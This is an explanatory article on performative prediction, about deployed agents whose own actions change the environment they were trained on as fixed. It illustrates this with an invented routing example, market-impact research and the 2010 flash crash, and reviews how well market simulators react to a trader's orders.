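# Agents whose own actions change the environment they were trained to treat as fixed

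## The fixed-environment assumption and how deployment breaks it

Engineers usually train a decision-making system on recorded data or in a simulation, then deploy it in the real world. The system's actions often change the world but can't change the recorded data. For example, a large trader's orders move the price it trades at, and a navigation app fills the road it recommends with traffic. A system can therefore pass every test on recorded data and still do badly in use, because using it changes the conditions under which it passed. Machine-learning researchers call a system or prediction *performative* when deploying it changes the data or outcomes used to judge it.

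### Policies, environments and frozen data

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning to act, a *policy* (written π) is a rule that maps an agent's observations to actions, or to probabilities over actions. "Send every driver down the main road" is a policy, and so is "send each driver down the main road with probability 0.6".

The agent acts in an environment, which the field models as a *Markov decision process*. This consists of the states the environment can be in, the actions open to the agent, a *reward* that scores each step with a number, and *transition dynamics*, which give the probability of each possible next state once the present state and the action are known. "Markov" means that the earlier history adds nothing to those probabilities. The value of a policy π in an environment M is the total reward it collects on average:

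V(π; M) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training a policy means searching for one with a high value.

Searching in the live environment is slow and sometimes dangerous, so developers use a substitute. *Logs* record past situations, what an earlier system or person did in them, and the results. *Replay* runs a new policy against recorded history. A *simulator* is a program that generates the next state itself. It can respond to individual actions (a simulated car turns when the policy turns the wheel) while keeping everything else, such as the habits of surrounding drivers, as its programmers set it. A substitute that stays the same whatever policy the developer later deploys is a *frozen environment*, written M₀.

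The *induced environment*, M(π), is the environment that results from deploying policy π. Training raises the policy's value in the training environment, V(π; M₀), and ordinary testing estimates that value, but the system's owner receives V(π; M(π)), its value in the induced environment. Ordinary testing misses the difference between the two. More test data from the same logs will not reveal it, because those data also come from M₀ and only make the estimate of V(π; M₀) more precise.

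The difference can also be a gain. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) splits a deployed predictor's error the same way, into its error under current conditions plus the change in error that deployment causes. A developer can reduce the first part by *learning*, the usual approach in machine learning, or the second by *steering*, which means pushing the world towards a state in which the model scores better.

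### New states, outside drift and induced change

Practitioners use "distribution shift" to describe any difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in deployment. The term covers three situations that need different remedies.

A policy may reach states it did not see in training even when the environment has not changed. For example, a delivery robot trained on logs from the ground floor takes the lift to the basement and gets stuck. The basement works as it always did, so training the robot on data from the basement would fix the problem.

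An environment may also drift for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives the example of an ageing population, which changes a hospital's patients whether or not the hospital uses a predictive model. Retraining on recent data lets a model follow such drift, but with a lag.

Induced change is caused by the policy itself, and it is the only kind of shift that is performative. In another of Fybish and Susnjak's examples, a model flags a discharged patient as likely to return, staff arrange extra follow-up care, and the patient stays well. The model had correctly learned the link between the patient's characteristics and readmission, but that link no longer holds because staff acted on the model's prediction. More data from before deployment would not have helped. Retraining may not help either, since the retrained model changes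 the outcomes again.

Real systems mostly face a mixture. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data at time t under a model θ as

D_t(θ) = (1 − w_t) D(θ) + w_t P_t

where D(θ) is the part that responds to the model, P_t is a part that moves for its own reasons, and the weight w_t sets the proportions. A hospital that sees its readmission rate fall cannot read w_t off the fall. It would need to know what the rate would have been without the model.

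The distinction between new states and induced change also depends on what counts as part of the state. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that deploying models is itself a kind of Markov decision process, in which the action is the choice of model and the transition is the world's response. Under this framing, the environment never changes, and the developer only reaches new states within it. The framing is correct but helps little in practice, because logs collected under one policy contain almost no information about how the world responds to a different one.

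### A thousand drivers and two roads

In an invented example of the mechanism, 1,000 drivers cross a town each morning by road A or road B. The trip takes 15 + a/100 minutes on A and 20 + b/100 minutes on B, where a and b are the numbers of drivers on each road. Before the app arrives, the drivers split evenly, so the logs record trips of 20 minutes on A and 25 on B, an average of 22.5.

A developer trains a routing app on these logs, with minus the travel time as the reward. A is faster for everybody in the frozen data, so the best policy sends everybody to A. Its frozen value is −20, a predicted saving of 2.5 minutes on the old average. But A takes 25 minutes with 1,000 cars on it, so the induced value is −25 and the average trip takes 2.5 minutes longer than before.

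The developer now tries *repeated retraining*, which means deploying a model, collecting the resulting data, fitting a new model to that data and deploying the new model. In the new logs, A takes 25 minutes, while B, which only a few stray cars used, takes 20. The retrained app therefore sends everybody to B, which then takes 30. In the next logs, the now empty A takes 15 minutes, so the app sends everybody back, and the cycle repeats for as long as the developer keeps retraining. From the second round onward, each version predicts a trip ten minutes shorter than the one drivers get.

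| Drivers on A | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (before the app) | 20 | 25 | 22.5 |
| 1,000 (first app) | 25 | 20 if empty | 25 |
| 0 (retrained app) | 15 if empty | 30 | 30 |
| 750 (stable split) | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 625 (best split) | 21.25 | 23.75 | about 22.2 |

With 750 drivers on A, both roads take 22.5 minutes, so fresh data give no reason to move anyone. The policy that produces this split is *performatively stable*, meaning it is the best policy for the environment it induces. However, it saves no time compared with the split the drivers had found without an app.

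The lowest average travel time comes from sending 625 drivers to A. That policy is *performatively optimal*, meaning that it does best when each policy is judged in the environment it would create. It is not stable, because anyone looking at its data would see B drivers taking two and a half minutes longer than A drivers and would want to move them to A. A developer who kept doing so would end up with 750 drivers on A and a higher average travel time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data there never contradict the model that produced them. A developer can check stability from the data at hand, but checking optimality requires knowing what would happen under policies that nobody has tried.

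### Forecasts that alter what they forecast

Social scientists described this problem long before anyone trained a policy. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was invalid because an authoritative forecast would prompt activity that changed the outcome. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) gave the popular name to predictions that make themselves true. In Merton's example, a solvent bank fails because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. Predictions of the return of Halley's comet, he noted, do not influence its orbit. In a footnote, he used the term "suicidal" for the opposite case, a prophecy that changes behaviour so that it fails.

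Merton also worried that the prophet can cite the bank's collapse as proof of having been right. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, defines such a prophecy as a belief that brings about its own truth while at least some of the people involved think it merely reflected the facts. A developer who retrains on fresh logs as if they described a fixed world makes the same mistake each time. Biggs's test is to ask whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome, but observing the outcome of a single belief rarely answers this. Experimenters have instead told teachers that certain pupils, in fact picked at random, had high potential, and compared those pupils' later results with the rest.

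In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon replied formally to Morgenstern. Simon considered election forecasts, which may draw voters to the predicted winner or to the underdog. Let x be the published forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, and R(x) the share that results once voters have read it. The forecast is correct if R(x) = x. At x = 0, R(x) − x cannot be negative, because a vote share cannot be below zero. At x = 1, it cannot be positive, because a vote share cannot exceed 100%. If R is continuous, so that small changes in the forecast make only small changes in the vote, R(x) − x must equal zero for some x from 0 to 1, and a forecast published at that value will be correct. For example, if an underdog effect gives R(x) = 0.7 − 0.4x, a forecast of 60% yields 46%, but a forecast of 50% yields exactly 50%.

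The argument proves that a correct forecast exists but does not show how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that to find it the forecaster must know R, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that, in a model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

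Continuity can also fail, as it does in the two-road example. If every driver takes whichever road the app lists as faster, a one-second change in the forecast can move all 1,000 of them, and the road listed as faster always turns out slower. A forecast could come true only if it gave equal times for both roads and the indifferent drivers happened to split 750 to 250.

A forecast can be accurate and still be undesirable. In Merton's parable, the rumour that the bank would collapse came true, but if depositors had kept trusting the bank, their trust would also have proved correct. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data, and that such predictions are often undesirable.

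The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes utterances such as "I apologize" that do something rather than report something. Perdomo and colleagues brought it into machine learning with *Performative Prediction* (2020). In the paper's opening example, a bank's model predicts that an applicant will default, so the bank charges the applicant more, which makes default more likely. The researchers also studied when repeated retraining settles.

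### What decides how large the error is

Much depends on whether the response amplifies the action or cancels it. Palacio-Vera separates "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, from "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a jam. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a simple formula for each case. In the amplifying case, an event that had probability p before the forecast p̂ ends up with probability λp̂ + (1 − λ)p, where λ measures how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. The visible error is then 1 − λ times the original error, so with λ at 0.75, a forecast that was 40 points off looks 10 points off. In the cancelling case, confident forecasts move the probability back towards 50%. By that formula, a 95% forecast for a candidate who had a 90% chance before the forecast reduces that chance to about 58%.

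So amplification hides errors, and cancellation can make a useful model look wrong. Fybish and Susnjak compare the readmission model with one that predicts death. Doctors who trust a prediction of death may withdraw life-saving treatment, and when the patient dies, the prediction is recorded as correct. The readmission model prevents the readmissions it predicts, so those predictions are recorded as wrong. Someone who judged the models by accuracy alone might keep the dangerous one and scrap the useful one. Cancellation also doesn't guarantee stability. The retrained routing app, for example, swings from one road to the other.

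The speed of the environment's response matters because a trial can only detect a response that occurs before the trial ends. Congestion builds within the hour, but people who move house because a commute has become shorter take years to do so, which is too long for a pilot study. The notation M(π) does not represent this delay. Neither does the basic theory of performative prediction, in which the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note. During a slow response, the real environment is somewhere between M₀ and M(π).

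The forecast's error also depends on the agent's footprint, the share of the environment that its actions affect. Suppose only n of the 1,000 drivers follow the first app while the rest split evenly as before. Road A then takes 20 + n/200 minutes. With ten followers, the forecast is off by three seconds and the app looks excellent. The average trip across the town is shortest at 250 followers. The gain disappears at 500, and beyond that the town would be better off without the app.

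Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, found a similar curve when they fed routes from real navigation services into traffic simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome. In heavy traffic in Rome, emissions were lowest when 20% of drivers followed Bing Maps, and at higher adoption they rose to as much as 9.1% above the level with no users. In Milan, however, Google Maps and the TomTom services still cut emissions by 19–22% at full adoption, perhaps because they sent cars to major roads that had been lightly used. The researchers requested routes based on typical rather than live traffic, so the simulated services could not adjust to congestion as real ones might. An eco-routing service, which weighs fuel use as well as time, followed much the same trend, so changing what the policy optimises for each driver did not remove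 the collective effect.

One driver's effect on traffic is too small to be worth measuring, but many drivers acting alike have a measurable effect. *Re-routing game* (2024) finds that models miss this herding when they treat each re-routing decision as independent. A small pilot can mislead for the same reason. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well predictions generalise from a sample of users when both the sample and the wider population react to them. In their worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions and the population negates them.

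An agent's effect on its environment is sometimes too small to matter. Rochberg (1967), in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, written for the RAND Corporation, cited a review of research on election polls that found no evidence of a large net effect on results, though some evidence of small ones. He also discussed a stock-trading manual whose writers assured readers that chart-following traders were too few to alter the market they charted. Rochberg found the argument unconvincing but knew of no evidence that its conclusion was wrong.

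## How an agent's own trades move the market it was trained on

Rochberg had no data on how large a trader must be before its orders alter the market. Exchanges have since recorded every order they receive, and researchers have used those records to measure *market impact*, the change in price that an agent's own orders cause. Trading is therefore one of the few fields where developers can roughly estimate the gap between the frozen and the induced environment.

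### One order in the book

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through a *limit order book*, a list of standing offers. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a number of shares at a stated price, and it waits in the book until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it. A market order immediately accepts the best standing offers. The highest price any buyer offers is the best bid, and the lowest price any seller will take is the best ask. The mid-price, halfway between the two, serves as the current price.

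In a hypothetical order book, the best bid is 99.99, and sellers offer 200 shares at 100.01, 300 at 100.02, 500 at 100.03 and 600 at 100.04. The mid-price is 100.00. A trader sends a market order to buy 1,000 shares, which uses up the offers at the three lowest prices, at an average of 100.023 per share. The best ask is now 100.04 and the mid-price is 100.015. This 1.5-cent rise in the mid-price is *direct impact*, the price change caused by using up existing orders.

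Other traders then respond, which produces *indirect impact*. Sellers may post new offers at 100.01, bringing the price back down. But buyers may suspect that whoever bought 1,000 shares knows something they don't and raise their bids, which keeps the price up or pushes it higher. Economists divide impact into a temporary or transient part, which fades, and a permanent part, which lasts.

Espana, Hafsi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models*, simulate both kinds of response. In their model each price level is a queue of waiting orders, whose length determines how often orders arrive, are cancelled or are filled by market orders. A purchase that empties the best ask raises the mid-price by half a tick (the smallest price step). With probability 0.7 the reference price at the centre of the book also moves up. If it does, with probability 0.85 the model redraws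 the whole book around the new level, which adds another half tick. The average jump is therefore (1 + 0.7 × 0.85)/2, or about 0.8 of a tick, and the next event reverses about 0.1 of a tick. A purchase of only half the best ask affects the mid-price only indirectly. The mid-price doesn't move at first but then drifts upwards, presumably because the shortened queue is more likely to run out.

If a developer replays the 1,000-share purchase against recorded history, the next snapshot still lists 200 shares at 100.01, because nobody bought them that day. A careful replay can charge the trader 100.023 a share instead of 100.01 to account for the immediate cost of using up the offers. But it can't show how other traders would have reacted to the purchase, because the recorded traders never saw it.

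### The square-root law

Large investors want far more shares than the book displays at any moment, so they split the purchase. A *metaorder* is one large trading decision carried out as many small orders, often over hours or days. Its average impact follows a simple formula, the square-root law:

I = σY(Q/V)^0.5

I is the average change in price from the start to the end of the metaorder, as a fraction of the price. Q is the number of shares in the metaorder, and V is the number the whole market trades in a day. σ is the daily volatility, the typical size of the price's daily move, and Y is a constant not far from 1. If σ is 2% and Y is 1, buying 1% of a day's volume raises the price by 0.2% and buying 4% raises it by 0.4%, so the first 1% moves the price as much as the next 3%.

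Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026) write in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* that the law holds across asset classes, trading venues and periods, typically for metaorders of up to about a tenth of a day's volume. They stress that execution speed hardly affects impact. A metaorder that makes up 1% of trading while it runs has essentially the same impact as one of equal size that makes up 0.1% and takes ten times as long.

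The best evidence on the exponent comes from Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* They used records of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019, with identifiers that let them follow individual trading desks, and treated each unbroken run of same-side market orders by one desk as a metaorder. Across 2,299 stock data points (they counted a stock again after a change in the trading system), the exponent averaged 0.489 with a standard deviation of 0.071. When they ran the same estimator on simulated prices that obeyed an exponent of exactly one half, it also averaged 0.489, with nearly as much spread. The shortfall from 0.5 is therefore a bias of the estimator, and most of the variation between stocks is sampling noise. The exponents of 1,293 individual traders also centred on one half.

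The constant Y is less settled. Sato and Kanazawa found an average of 0.842 across stocks and 1.501 across traders. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, studied Apple shares over 178 trading days and found that a square root fitted market impact far better than a straight line. He estimated Y at 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. However, he had to reconstruct the metaorders from anonymous trades, and he fixed the exponent at one half when estimating Y.

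Measured impact also includes price rises that would have happened without the trader, because people buy when they expect a price to rise. Bouchaud and colleagues write the observed return as x = y + j, where j is the trader's impact and y is the return the market would have produced without the trader, which nobody observes. The two parts do seem to behave differently after the last small order. The price usually falls back to a permanent level below its peak, and for traders with no private information that level is close to the starting price. An older theory assumes "fair pricing", under which the price settles at the average the buyer paid. Since the price climbs as the square root of the amount bought so far, that average leaves two thirds of the peak rise in place.

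Researchers disagree about why the exponent is one half. One explanation is that offers in the visible order book grow steadily more plentiful further from the current price, so an order that fills against them moves the price in proportion to the square root of its size. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) tests this in a simulated market by disabling one mechanism at a time. The law broke down only when traders stopped splitting their orders or when new offers stopped replacing the ones used up, so a static book is not enough to produce the law.

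Bonart's *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026) starts instead from the observation that price changes are close to unpredictable. It argues that if they stay unpredictable whether or not a given investor trades, the impacts of that investor's orders must add up like the steps of a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. Bouchaud and colleagues reply that this typical distance is different from the walk's average displacement, which is zero. They argue that the random walk could explain average impact only if other traders could detect when a metaorder began, which is very hard when trades are anonymous. Their firm, Capital Fund Management, has repeatedly looked for signs that other traders detect its metaorders and found very little. The answer matters to developers because a simulator that produces the right impact curve through the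 wrong mechanism may become inaccurate when a policy trades in an unfamiliar way.

### A trade that pays only when it is small

An invented trade shows what the law does to a policy trained without it. A model correctly forecasts that a stock will rise by 20 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). Let σY be 100 basis points and let q be the fraction of daily volume the policy buys. Peak impact is then 100√q, and the average cost is two thirds of that. The policy sells at the forecast price, so its profit, as a multiple of the value of a day's trading, is

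q(20 − 66.7√q) basis points.

Profit is highest at q = 4%, where its slope, 20 − 100√q, reaches zero. At that size the policy's own buying has pushed the price up by 20 basis points, so the last share costs as much as it will sell for. At 9% the average cost is 20 basis points, so the profit is zero. The table assumes that the market trades $100 million of the stock a day.

| Share of daily volume | Average impact cost | Profit in a replay without impact | Profit with impact |
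|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.7 basis points | $2,000 | $1,333 |
| 4% | 13.3 | $8,000 | $2,667 |
| 9% | 20 | $18,000 | $0 |
| 16% | 26.7 | $32,000 | −$10,667 |

In the replay, profit grows in proportion to trade size, so training pushes the policy to the largest trade its limits allow. As with the routing app, a small live trial would not reveal the mistake, because a trade of 0.01% of daily volume costs only about 0.7 basis points on average.

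Many developers charge a flat fee per trade to stand in for impact. With a fee of 10 basis points, the replay shows a profit of 10 basis points on every share, no matter how many the policy buys. The fee is too high for purchases below 2.25% of daily volume and too low for larger ones. Updating the fee from live results doesn't help much. A trader buying 4% would observe an average cost of 13.3 basis points, conclude that each further share earns 6.7, and buy more. A trader who raises the size gradually, based on the costs in the logs, would keep buying more until purchases reached 9%, where the profit is gone. Similarly, the routing app could settle only at a split that saved no time.

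The right size is also sensitive to Y. The best q is (20/σY)², so a developer who believes σY is 50 when it is 100 will buy 16% instead of 4% and lose $10,667. Vasaikar's bias correction changed his estimate of Y by about a factor of two, so knowing the exponent precisely is not enough to choose a size.

The example overstates the trader's profit because it assumes that selling doesn't move the price. If selling costs as much as buying, and the impact of the purchase has faded by the time of the sale, the most profitable trade size drops to 1% and the profit disappears at 2.25%.

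### Urgency and the risk of waiting

A trader who has decided how much to trade must still choose how fast. Buying quickly pushes the price up, but buying slowly exposes the trader to price moves unrelated to the order. Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss described this trade-off in 2001.

A simple version has the trader buy X shares at an even pace over a time T. Suppose temporary impact adds c × X/T to the price of each share, in proportion to the speed of buying. The total is then cX²/T. (Permanent impact, if proportional to size, costs the same at any speed and drops out of the choice.) The shares not yet bought are exposed to random price moves, and if s² is the variance of the price per unit of time, the variance of the total bill is s²X²T/3. A trader who minimises the average cost plus k times the variance, where k measures dislike of risk, should take

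T = √(3c/(ks²)).

So traders should take longer when impact is high and buy faster when prices are volatile. In training without impact, c = 0 and the best T is also 0, so any policy with even slight risk aversion learns to buy everything at once. A trader indifferent to risk has k = 0 and should use all the time available. In the standard Almgren–Chriss model, that means buying equal amounts at equal intervals, a schedule called time-weighted average price (TWAP).

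This model and the square-root law don't fully agree. In the model, halving the speed halves the temporary cost per share, whereas measured impact hardly depends on speed. Trading slowly may therefore save less than Almgren and Chriss assumed, at least at the speeds institutions use. But these measurements don't justify sending the whole order at once, because they come from split orders, and in the 2026 order-book simulation the law failed when the splitting stopped.

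### Agents trained with impact

In *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, Abbade and Costa (2026) trained five standard reinforcement-learning algorithms to trade the shares in the NASDAQ 100 index, using daily data from 2010 onwards and keeping 2025 for the final test. One version of each environment charged a flat 10 basis points. The other used Almgren–Chriss costs, in which the cost of trading a share rises with the order's fraction of daily volume, and each trade shifts later prices by an amount that halves every five days.

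The clearest difference was in turnover, the share of the portfolio traded each day. In the stock-trading environment, an agent using the TD3 algorithm with default settings had a turnover of 19% under the flat fee, at a cost of $200,000 a day. With impact costs, the same algorithm's turnover was 1%, at a cost of $8,000 a day. Nearly all the trading under the flat fee had added little. With impact costs, total return fell from 22% to 18%, but returns were steadier, and the Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) rose slightly, from 0.8 to 0.9.

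Impact costs alone didn't stop overtrading. With its default settings, another algorithm, PPO, still raised its turnover from 2.2% to 7.9% during training. Tuning the settings limited the rise to between 0.5% and 1.5%.

The returns are harder to interpret. Tuned PPO made 34% under the flat fee and 25% with impact costs, while tuned TD3 rose from 24% to 30%. An index fund with equal holdings made 19%. In a separate environment that allowed borrowing and short selling, one algorithm improved greatly with impact costs and another got worse. A single test year is weak evidence about which algorithm is better. More importantly, Abbade and Costa tested each agent under the same costs it had trained with. PPO earned its 34% in a market where large orders were too cheap, and the natural next experiment is to charge that policy realistic costs and measure how much of its return remains. Their environments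 also replay recorded market history and add a cost formula, so no simulated trader responds to the agent.

In the queue-reactive model of Espana and colleagues, simulated order flow responds to the agent's trades. The researchers took the model's settings from an earlier study of France Télécom shares between 2010 and 2012, then trained an agent to buy 25 units of stock within ten minutes. About every 25 seconds, the agent could buy nothing, half the volume offered at the best ask, or all of it. Its score was the negative of what it paid above the starting price, minus a penalty for any shares left unbought.

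The agent averaged −0.259 over 20,000 test runs, compared with −0.365 for TWAP and −0.342 for the best rule that bought a fixed fraction of the shares offered at the best ask at regular intervals. Its costs were 29% lower than TWAP's, and it almost always finished on time. It traded at irregular intervals, buying quickly when many shares were offered at the best ask and otherwise waiting.

Its advantage depended on seeing the order book, since a simulator that reacts is of limited use to an agent that cannot observe the reaction. An agent that observed only the time, the price and the amount still to buy, and could take only all or none of the best ask, scored −0.386, worse than TWAP. Adding the number of shares at the best ask brought the score to −0.325, adding the number at the best bid brought it to −0.290, and the option of buying half accounted for the rest of the improvement.

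The trained agent also beat the benchmarks when the researchers varied the two probabilities that govern how the simulated book moves after a queue empties. These tests all used one family of models, so they don't show whether real traders would respond as the simulated book does. The study shows that an agent can learn to trade well against a reacting book, but it didn't include an agent trained on replay, the usual method, so it doesn't measure how badly that method does.

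### A selling program on 6 May 2010

A hand-coded rule can have the same flaw. On 6 May 2010 the main US share indices, already down more than 4%, fell a further 5–6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as fast. The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), jointly investigated this "flash crash", and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carries an edited version of their summary.

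At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The sale took about twenty minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using human traders and algorithms that did consider price and time.

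The program followed a fixed rule, not a learned policy, and used recent volume as a measure of how much selling the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell within moments, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them. Volume rose, so the program sold faster. Shortly after 2:45, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Standing offers to buy fell to less than 1% of their morning level, and the price dropped 1.7% in about 15 seconds. The exchange's systems then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

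A little invented arithmetic shows how the program's sales could feed back into its own speed. Other traders exchange m contracts a minute for their own reasons, and each contract the program sells leads to r resales within the minute. If the program settles at a rate of s contracts a minute, then s = 0.09(m + (1 + r)s), which gives

s = 0.09m/(1 − 0.09(1 + r)).

With no resales, the program sells at about 10% of m. With five resales per contract, it sells at about 20% of m, even though demand for the contracts hasn't grown. Beyond about ten resales per contract, it sells faster every minute until it has nothing left to sell. A test on recorded volume would not reveal either effect, because the program's sales can't change that volume.

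CME Group, which owns the exchange, disputed that the program was to blame. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and that more than half of its selling took place while the market was rising (CME Group, 2010). Waddell & Reed, the firm widely named as the seller, similarly argued that a rally during its trade suggested the trade was not moving the price (FOW, *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*).

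The 5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. When volume is rising, a program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume accounts for less than 9% of current volume. If volume doubles within a minute, the program's share is 4.5%, even though it is selling faster than before. Total volume is also a poor measure when firms are passing the same contracts back and forth. Between 2:32 and 2:45 the program sold about 35,000 contracts. The regulators calculated that, over the same minutes, investors trading for longer-term reasons together sold 30,000 more contracts than they bought, so the program's sales were larger than the whole imbalance.

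CME Group's case is stronger on the other conditions in the market. Standing offers to buy E-Minis had already fallen by 55% before the program started, and other longer-term investors sold more than the program did. Its point about the rally also agrees with the regulators' figures, which imply that the program sold about 40,000 contracts after 2:45, mostly as prices climbed. The program followed the same rule during the collapse and the recovery, so its impact must have depended heavily on how many buyers were waiting, which the rule did not take into account.

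## Whether a simulated market reacts as a real one does

In a simulation, a developer can run the same day twice, with and without an order, and measure the order's impact as the difference between the two prices. Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019) point out in *ABIDES* that this comparison is impossible in a real market, where the order is either placed or not. The measurement is useful only if the simulated market responds as the real one would.

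Developers use three kinds of test market: replays of recorded orders, populations of simulated traders, and generative models trained to produce order messages. The last two are *reactive simulators*, meaning their later behaviour depends on the agent's earlier actions.

### Why prices move in a replay

A replay of order-book snapshots ignores the agent's purchases. A more careful replay feeds the recorded orders, along with the agent's own, one at a time into a program that matches buyers with sellers as an exchange does. The shares the agent buys are then no longer for sale, so the mid-price rises. This direct impact doesn't require other traders to react.

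Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, replayed one morning's trading 100 times, each time adding a single order to buy twice as many shares as the best ask offered. The mid-price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path. It drifted back because the recorded sellers had been trading in a market where nobody made the added purchase, so their later orders still offered shares at around the old price and replaced the ones that had been bought.

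Replay can overstate an agent's impact on the price while it is trading and understate it afterwards. In *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*, Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023) spread a purchase over five minutes, making it about 70% of all trading in that time. The price rose further in replay than in a generative simulator, where new sell orders refilled the book more often. When the purchase ended, the replayed price quickly returned to its recorded path, while part of the rise remained in the generative simulator. A large standing offer to buy barely moved the replayed price, because the recorded traders could not respond to it.

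The more the agent trades, the less the replayed order book resembles the one the recorded traders saw. Researchers still train agents on replayed books. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) uses them and acknowledges that they leave out other traders' reactions.

### Populations of simulated traders

ABIDES is an open-source market simulator in which programmed traders send messages to a simulated exchange. A typical background trader periodically makes a noisy estimate of what the share is worth, then buys if the price is below that estimate or sells if it is above it.

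Byrd and colleagues gave every trader a separate stream of random numbers. If all the traders shared one stream, an extra draw by the agent under test would change the numbers the others received, and those traders would behave differently for no economic reason. With separate streams, two runs from the same seed differ only because of the agent's order and the reactions it causes. *Exact conditional simulation of Point processes* (2026) applies a similar idea to mathematical models of order flow, using the same random noise to simulate the market with and without the trade.

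Balch and colleagues ran 100 such pairs with 100 simulated traders. In one run of each pair, the agent bought every share on offer within 1% of the best price. This time the price settled at a new level. The other traders' holdings had changed, so they valued the next share differently, and some accepted the new best price instead of waiting for the one they wanted. The researchers thought this result was closer to existing models of impact, but they did not conclude that simulated traders were more realistic than replay.

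Simulated traders react only as their programmers decided they would. Checking those decisions is difficult because public order records don't identify who placed each order. Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues (2019), in *Get Real*, compared two populations of traders simulated in ABIDES with real markets. The population with several types of trader resembled the real data more closely than the one with a single simple type. However, its trading was quietest near the open and the close, when real markets are busiest. A simulated population can therefore show how a specified mix of traders would respond to an order, but a developer needs other evidence that the real market contains that mix.

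### Models that generate the next order

A generative order-book model works much like a language model. It learns from recorded messages (new orders, cancellations and trades) to predict the next one. To simulate a market, the developer samples a message from the model, applies it to the order book, adds it to the model's input and repeats. An agent's orders can enter this input too, so they can influence every later message. *TradeFM* (2026) proposes using such a model as a reactive market for training execution agents.

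These models learn their reactions from data, so nobody has to specify how traders behave. But developers have mostly judged them by how closely their output resembles recorded trading. *LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard set of such comparisons, covering quantities such as the gap between the best bid and ask, the volumes on offer and the time between messages. In its tests, errors grew the longer a model ran, because it relied increasingly on its own imperfect output.

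LOB-Bench also measures the average price move after each of six types of event. One model, LOBS5, reproduced most of the resulting curves for Alphabet shares. Its average distance from the real curves was 2.45, compared with 126 for another model. However, the test averages over events that occur naturally in the real and generated streams, and doesn't insert any extra orders.

Coletta and colleagues distinguish "realism in isolation", how realistic a simulated market looks when no outside agent is acting in it, from "interactive realism", how realistically it responds to one. Replayed historical data is perfectly realistic in isolation because it is real, but it doesn't respond to the agent, so its interactive realism can't be judged.

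An invented example shows why the first kind of realism doesn't guarantee the second. Suppose that in a stock's records, 70% of buy orders are followed by another buy. Large investors might be splitting their purchases, so that the next buy often comes from the same investor, or other traders might see a buy and copy it. The records are anonymous and could look identical in both cases. Suppose an outsider then buys once and stops. The next order is as likely to be a sale as a purchase if splitting explains the pattern, but has a 70% chance of being a purchase if copying does. A model trained on the records predicts 70% either way, since that is the rate in the records. It would match the statistics perfectly but still get the outsider's impact wrong if splitting is the cause.

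In real markets, runs of same-side orders seem to come mostly from traders splitting large orders, and very little from traders following one another, according to *Microstructure Modes* (2024), which fits a statistical model to trading in Eurostoxx futures. When the paper adds a metaorder to the model, it has to discard the further same-side orders the model predicts, to avoid counting the splitting twice. It calls this correction an approximation whose accuracy is hard to quantify. Even with the correction, peak impact rises in proportion to the metaorder's size instead of following the square-root law.

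*Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes the general problem. A model trained to predict sequences treats an action as evidence about whatever usually causes that action. Its predictions are therefore wrong when a hidden cause, such as an investor's plan to keep buying, affects both the action and what follows. The remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions, which carry no information about that cause, but this requires a causal model of the market.

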